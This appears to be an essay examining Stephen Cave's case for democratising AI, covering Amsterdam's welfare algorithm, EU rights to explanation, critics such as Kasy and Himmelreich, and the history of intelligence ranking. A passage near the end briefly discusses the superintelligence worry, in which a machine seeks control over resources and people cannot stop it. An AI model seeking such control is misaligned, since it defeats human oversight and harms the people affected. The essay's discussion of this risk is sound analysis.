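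A veto would have done more, though it would not have produced fair decisions. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, and the city's own analysis found that they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always regarded the old process as discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with living costs, paperwork and official distrust instead. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Inclusion might matter most when an institution is deciding what to build, because that is the most important decision and it comes before engineers choose variables.

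People outside the welfare system may also misjudge what those inside it want. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, people who do not receive benefits systematically overestimate how much recipients trust AI, even when researchers pay them to judge accurately. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in development. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly in the study, but an appeal can still help people who distrust the system, since its main purpose is to correct mistakes.

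### Reasons and appeals

A more diverse group of officials might have built a better court for Josef K., but he would still need to know the charge and have somewhere to contest it. Cave's remedy does not provide either, though European law has begun to do so in a limited way.

The most important ruling so far concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract by an Austrian operator because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitled the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm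 is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

This directly addresses the kind of secrecy K. meets, but it helps less with learned models that even their builders cannot follow. An explanation may also fail to justify the decision, as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues about credit scoring. In the invented example, the company could truthfully tell a woman that she would have been shortlisted without the word "women's" on her CV. That would explain her rejection without justifying it, but it would give her grounds for a complaint. If the clue were instead the verb "executed", the explanation would sound harmless, and she would need figures for all the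 applicants to see the discrimination.

The GDPR also gives people the right to human intervention and the right to contest certain automated decisions. However, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that the provision covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An institution can avoid it by having a person make the final decision. The official entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, states that there was "no automated decision-making" because employees reviewed every flag and decided every application.

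Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in this respect because it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final choice. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entitles the affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

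As of December 2026, this right has little practical effect. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that summer postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For systems used in areas such as employment and access to essential services, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the practical reach of Article 86 follows the same timetable. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

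Even then, Article 86 will give people reasons for a decision but no way to appeal it. Under Article 85, anyone may complain to the authority that supervises AI systems, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its monitoring. Anyone who wants the decision reconsidered will have to rely on other law, such as the GDPR or a country's ordinary rules for challenging officials and employers.

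## What Cave means by democratising AI, and what his critics would add

The Guardian's headline used "democratise" for a demand about who takes part in AI, but technology companies were already using the word for something else. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings, based mainly on how AI companies talk. Democratising use means putting AI in more people's hands, as Microsoft promised in 2016 when it spoke of taking AI out of the ivory towers. Democratising development means helping more people design and build it. Democratising profits means sharing the money, for instance through taxes or a "Windfall Clause", a company's advance commitment to give away part of any enormous profit. Democratising governance means giving the people affected a say in who may build or use AI, and for what.

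Cave mostly wants to democratise the development of AI and, to a lesser extent, its governance. He wants people from excluded and harmed groups to help build and deploy AI, and in the speech he also wants them involved in decisions about its impact. He doesn't discuss profits. Wider use of AI would do little for the people he has in mind, since a defendant whom a program scores as likely to reoffend gains nothing from being able to run the program themselves.

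The four aims can conflict. A tool for discovering drugs can also find poisons, so a well-informed public might vote to restrict it, in which case democratic governance would reduce democratic use. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, because wider access is only worth having if the people it affects want it. This matters for Cave's argument because developers could meet his demand about development without making governance more democratic. More than 1,000 volunteers from around the world built the language model BLOOM, which works in 46 languages, over a year. The company Hugging Face coordinated the work and the French government helped fund it. Few AI projects have been so open, but that openness gives benefit claimants no say in whether their local welfare office uses a model like BLOOM.

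It is also not obvious that Cave's kind of participation is democratic. Seger and colleagues point out that people who join participatory exercises have usually selected themselves, so the participants have only a weak claim to speak for everyone else. Seger and colleagues prefer assemblies chosen by lot to mirror the population and informed by experts and interested groups. Cave would choose people because of what institutions have done to them, which can produce a very different group. Suppose 5 per cent of a city's residents live on benefits, and the city draws 12 residents at random to judge a welfare algorithm. The chance that none of them lives on benefits is 0.95¹², or about 54 per cent. Reserving places in proportion to each group's size would give claimants roughly one of the 12 seats. Other claimants could give evidence, but that falls well short of being "fully involved in decisions".

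### Who works in AI

In the Guardian article, Cave supported his case with two figures from 2018. Women made up 22 per cent of AI professionals, and more than 100 researchers failed to get visas for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference held in Montreal that December. Cave (2020) later reported in *The Problem with Intelligence* that women held just under a third of technical jobs at Netflix, a fifth at Google and Microsoft, and a smaller share at Twitter and Uber.

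The two figures in the article reflect different obstacles. Companies can change whom they hire, but they cannot issue visas, so governments are responsible for part of the exclusion that troubles Cave. The figures also give little information about the poor or the disabled. A woman with a well-paid job in machine learning belongs to a group that institutions have excluded, but she is unlikely to depend on a welfare office's software. Hiring her is worthwhile for reasons of fairness alone, but Cowgill's experiment gives little reason to expect that it will make the software fairer.

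Cave's 2020 paper offers an explanation for why so few women work in AI. He draws on research by Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues, who found that academics in different fields differ in how much they think success depends on sheer brilliance, with computer scientists putting more weight on it than psychologists. The fields that emphasise brilliance most have fewer women and fewer African Americans. Leslie and colleagues attribute this to a widespread association of raw talent with men, and to similar stereotypes about race. The stereotype about women might undermine their performance, lead colleagues to underrate them, or lead them to work elsewhere.

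This is a correlation between fields, and the causation could partly run the other way, since fields full of men may come to talk more about genius. Cave also cites an experiment by Emilio Castilla and Stephen Benard, who found that managers favoured men over equally good women more strongly in organisations that stressed merit. If that holds in AI, a company could recruit more widely and still drive people out through the way it talks about talent.

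### Whether the people a system fails see its faults

Cave's argument also depends on the premise that people whom power has failed are well placed to see what is wrong with it. Standpoint theory in philosophy is a developed form of this idea. A modest version is quite plausible. Someone with irregular wages will quickly notice that a benefits form assumes a steady monthly income, while the official who designed it may never have had reason to consider this. The claim that such people see the faults *best* is much bolder. A claimant sees only one or a few cases, and cannot tell from those whether the system makes more mistakes about women than about men. Finding that out takes a statistical test, as it did with Amsterdam's Smart Check.

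A further difficulty is that the more Kafkaesque an institution is, the less its victims can say about what to repair, because they cannot find out how it works. Josef K. knows that something is badly wrong with the court, but he never learns its procedures and so would be a poor guide to them. Cave could answer that this is a reason to bring the victims inside, where they would have access to the files. That seems right, but it makes his remedy depend on the transparency that he otherwise treats as one of its results.

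Kafka belonged to the German-speaking Jewish minority in Prague, which would make him an outsider of the kind Cave wants to hear from. But he was also a lawyer and, from 1908, an official at the Workers' Accident Insurance Institute in Prague. His duties included sorting firms into risk classes and dealing with employers who objected to their classification, so he knew from daily practice how an office fits messy cases into categories.

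Kafka's life alone can't show whether his minority background or his insurance work mattered more. Many people in Prague belonged to a minority or worked in insurance without writing anything like *The Trial*. Still, the combination fits Cave's proposal better than the simple idea that victims see most clearly. It suggests that the useful critic may be someone from an excluded group who also works inside the institution, which is roughly what inclusion would produce. Kafka's example is less encouraging about what such a critic would achieve, since he put his insight into a novel he never finished.

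Others have since argued for early involvement on more practical grounds. Philippa Webb, a professor of public international law at Oxford, suggests in *Why do so many AI tools end up in the AI graveyard?* (2026) that involving communities from the outset could be the key to making AI tools work, when so many never get beyond a pilot. Institutions are easier to persuade with this argument than with Cave's because they could accept it purely out of self-interest, but it would give them no reason to listen when a community says it does not want the tool at all.

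### Ownership and control

Miranda Hall made a more radical objection in a published reply to Cave's article. Hall argued that including people in systems that others own leaves power with the owners. On this view, the owners of a company that hires a more varied staff still decide what the work is for. Hall therefore wanted collective control of the infrastructure that AI runs on.

The economist Maximilian Kasy has since developed a similar position in *The Means of Prediction* (2025). According to Jacobin's *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI*, Kasy adapts Marx's idea that class power rests on control of the means of production. The "means of prediction" are data, computing infrastructure, technical expertise and energy, and whoever controls them chooses an algorithm's objective. A social media company, for example, wants its algorithm to predict which advertisements people will click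 on. The algorithm keeps people scrolling by provoking outrage and envy, because that serves the company's objective. Kasy proposes democratic control of the means of prediction.

The social media case illustrates Hall's point. If the company doubles the number of women and minority engineers on the team but still tells them all to maximise clicks, the team may well get more clicks because it understands a wider range of users, but the teenagers who use the product will be no better off. Hiring a more diverse team changes the outcome only if the new engineers can change the objective.

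Kasy's account is less convincing when it treats bad outcomes as design choices. Jacobin describes an algorithm's unfair treatment of thousands of black mortgage applicants in 2019 as such a choice. An institution does choose what to predict and where to set the cut-off, but a model fitted to old records can exclude a group without anyone intending it. The same would be true for a democratically controlled lender, so control of the objective is only part of the answer.

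Cave shares much of the diagnosis, but his texts contain the beginnings of a reply. Most of the institutions he lists as entrenched interests are already public: councils, judiciaries, police forces and militaries. Kafka's court is not run for shareholders either. Amsterdam's elected government owned Smart Check and overrode the welfare recipients' objections. So public ownership does not guarantee the people affected any control, and Cave is right to ask separately who takes part in the decisions.

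Cave's answer is weaker where the owner is a private company. In the speech, he hopes that the Ada Lovelace Institute will influence the institutions that deploy AI. The institute can try to persuade a company to give up a profitable objective, but it cannot force it to. That would require legal powers or a controlling vote, and Cave doesn't call for either.

### The case against more participation

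Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* that involving more people in more decisions about AI takes a great deal of time and money, duplicates what government institutions already do, and is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompt it. Himmelreich would rather make public administration itself more democratic.

The time and money that consultation takes are a particular problem for Cave's version, which would have developers consult the poor, the disabled and the colonised. These people would have to read the documents and attend the meetings, and many of them have less time and money to spare than anyone else involved. Paying them would help, but somebody would still have to decide which of thousands of systems to consult them about.

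Cave would presumably answer that the existing institutions failed these groups. The Amsterdam case partly supports both men. Participation was hardly redundant there, since the welfare recipients objected long before the elected councillors knew of the project. But a stronger role for those councillors, which is closer to Himmelreich's remedy than to Cave's, might have stopped the pilot. Cave need not reject that remedy, because his speech credits the progress of the twentieth century partly to demands for rights and accountability. But he does not explain how the two remedies should fit together, for example which decisions a regulator should take and which need the affected people to take part.

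### Intelligence, rank and the fear of superintelligence

*The Problem with Intelligence* gives a different history of AI from the one in the Guardian article. Cave argues that people have used the concept of intelligence to justify ruling over others. Aristotle held that those with more reason should govern and that those who lacked it were slaves by nature. European colonisers used a similar argument. In the nineteenth century Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", set out to show that mental ability was inherited and determined success in life.

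Intelligence testing then spread through American institutions. During the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million US Army recruits. Carl Brigham used the results in 1923 to rank races by intelligence, and went on to create the SAT, the college admissions test. He later admitted that the racial analysis was baseless, but by then it had helped bring about stricter immigration laws. Cave argues that the word "intelligence" still has these associations, so he objects when AI researchers attribute "everything that civilization has to offer" to human intelligence. He takes no position on whether intelligence tests measure something real, but notes that they are not even designed to measure wisdom or altruism.

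In the speech, the intelligence in AI is a bureaucracy's and has little to do with any individual's, whereas in the paper it is a quality by which people rank individuals. The two histories overlap in the army tests, where a large organisation gave each person a score and used it to decide what to do with them. For Cave's purposes, these tests are a better precursor to a credit-scoring system than the theorem-proving Logic Theorist, though the connection is in what they are for. Brigham's tests do not explain how a modern neural network works, or why its builders cannot follow it.

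Cave also uses this history to explain the fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He argues that people in a culture that has long taught that the clever are entitled to rule will naturally worry that cleverer machines will enslave them. He quotes the researcher Kate Crawford's remark that the loudest voices in this debate were "affluent white men", and suggests that they have the most to lose because their position rests on a claim to superior intelligence. He adds that people who already live under self-declared superiors might be less concerned, though he offers no survey to show this.

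This may well be part of why some people have the fear, but it doesn't show that the fear is unfounded. Cave says only that the fear becomes "easier to understand". The worry about superintelligence is about what a machine could do, and it requires only that the machine pursues some aim that conflicts with human interests and that people can't stop it. Someone who rejects Aristotle's claim about who has a right to rule, and thinks intelligence confers no rights at all, can accept both conditions.

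His history gives more reason to doubt the assumption, common in films, that an intelligent machine would want to dominate. There is no obvious reason why a machine should share the ambitions of a colonial governor. People who take the risk seriously usually reply that a machine wouldn't need those ambitions to seek control, because control over resources is useful for almost any aim. Cave's paper does not address that argument.

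Cave did not want to set aside the long-term questions either. In a 2019 article with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge colleague who studies catastrophic risks, he argued for bridging the gap between people focused on AI's present harms and those focused on much more powerful future systems. The Kafka comparison supports this, since an institution that cannot explain or correct its decisions about loans is unlikely to manage a far more capable system well. The 2020 paper is less conciliatory, at least in tone. It suggests that the anxieties of the well-off may draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, and raises the possibility that concern for the jobs of lawyers and other professionals was out of proportion. Cave allowed that this concern could be partly legitimate, and it looks considerably more legitimate now that language models do much of the same work.

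### What Cave holds now

Since 2019 Cave has written more about the stories and images that surround AI, often with Kanta Dihal, who now teaches science communication at Imperial College London. Their paper *The Whiteness of AI* (2020) is about the tendency to portray intelligent machines as white, in colour, ethnicity or both. Dihal, in *Publications*, reports that it had 10,000 reads in its first month and coverage in over 100 media outlets, a far wider reach than academic philosophy usually has. The two also worked with Kerry McInerney and Eleanor Drage on how films portray AI scientists. McInerney describes the typical character as a lone genius or child prodigy, which is the same idea of brilliance that Cave thinks keeps women out of the field.

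In a recent podcast interview, The Good Robot's *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave*, Cave describes these stories as a mythology, meaning a large and sometimes contradictory set of stories that explain the world and express what it should be like. Both words in "artificial intelligence" are part of this mythology. Europeans contrasted the artificial with the natural, and treated their superior technology as proof that they were entitled to take other people's land. The concept of intelligence had a history of use in ranking people and in eugenics. Cave thinks the name caught on in the 1950s, ahead of rivals such as "cybernetics" and "automata studies", because it drew on these older ideas. In an earlier conversation, *Intelligence and the future of artificial intelligence* (Cave and Cammers-Goodwin, 2024), he similarly described the new field as trying to ride the wave of enthusiasm for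 intelligence testing. But John McCarthy, who chose the name, said he wanted to keep his distance from cybernetics.

Bureaucracy was central in 2019 but has little part in this newer account. One advantage of the change is that a story about the field's name and image applies to neural networks as much as to rule-based programs. But it explains less about automated decisions. If McCarthy had called the field "automata studies", a credit model trained on the same records would reject the same people. The mythology more directly affects who wants to work in AI and what they hope to build.

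Cave remains optimistic about technology. He tells The Good Robot that "we mustn't be anti-tech", and points to falling poverty and longer lives. He thinks good technology, such as a working sewer system, stays in the background and helps people do what gives their lives purpose. But people need to be able to see a system that is used to decide on their loans or benefits.

The interview marked the publication of a short book by Cave and Dihal on the origin myths of AI, which is free to download from Cambridge University Press. The podcast's web page calls the book *Imagining AI*, but that is the title of their earlier collection of essays by many contributors on how different cultures picture intelligent machines (Cave and Dihal, 2023). Oxford University Press published that collection, and only three of its chapters are open access.

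Cave is now a professor and the academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and he co-directs Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity with Anna Korhonen, according to the institute's *People*. Rachel Adams has succeeded him as the centre's executive director. She founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, which, according to the institute's *Dr Rachel Adams*, works on inclusive and equitable approaches to using and governing AI.
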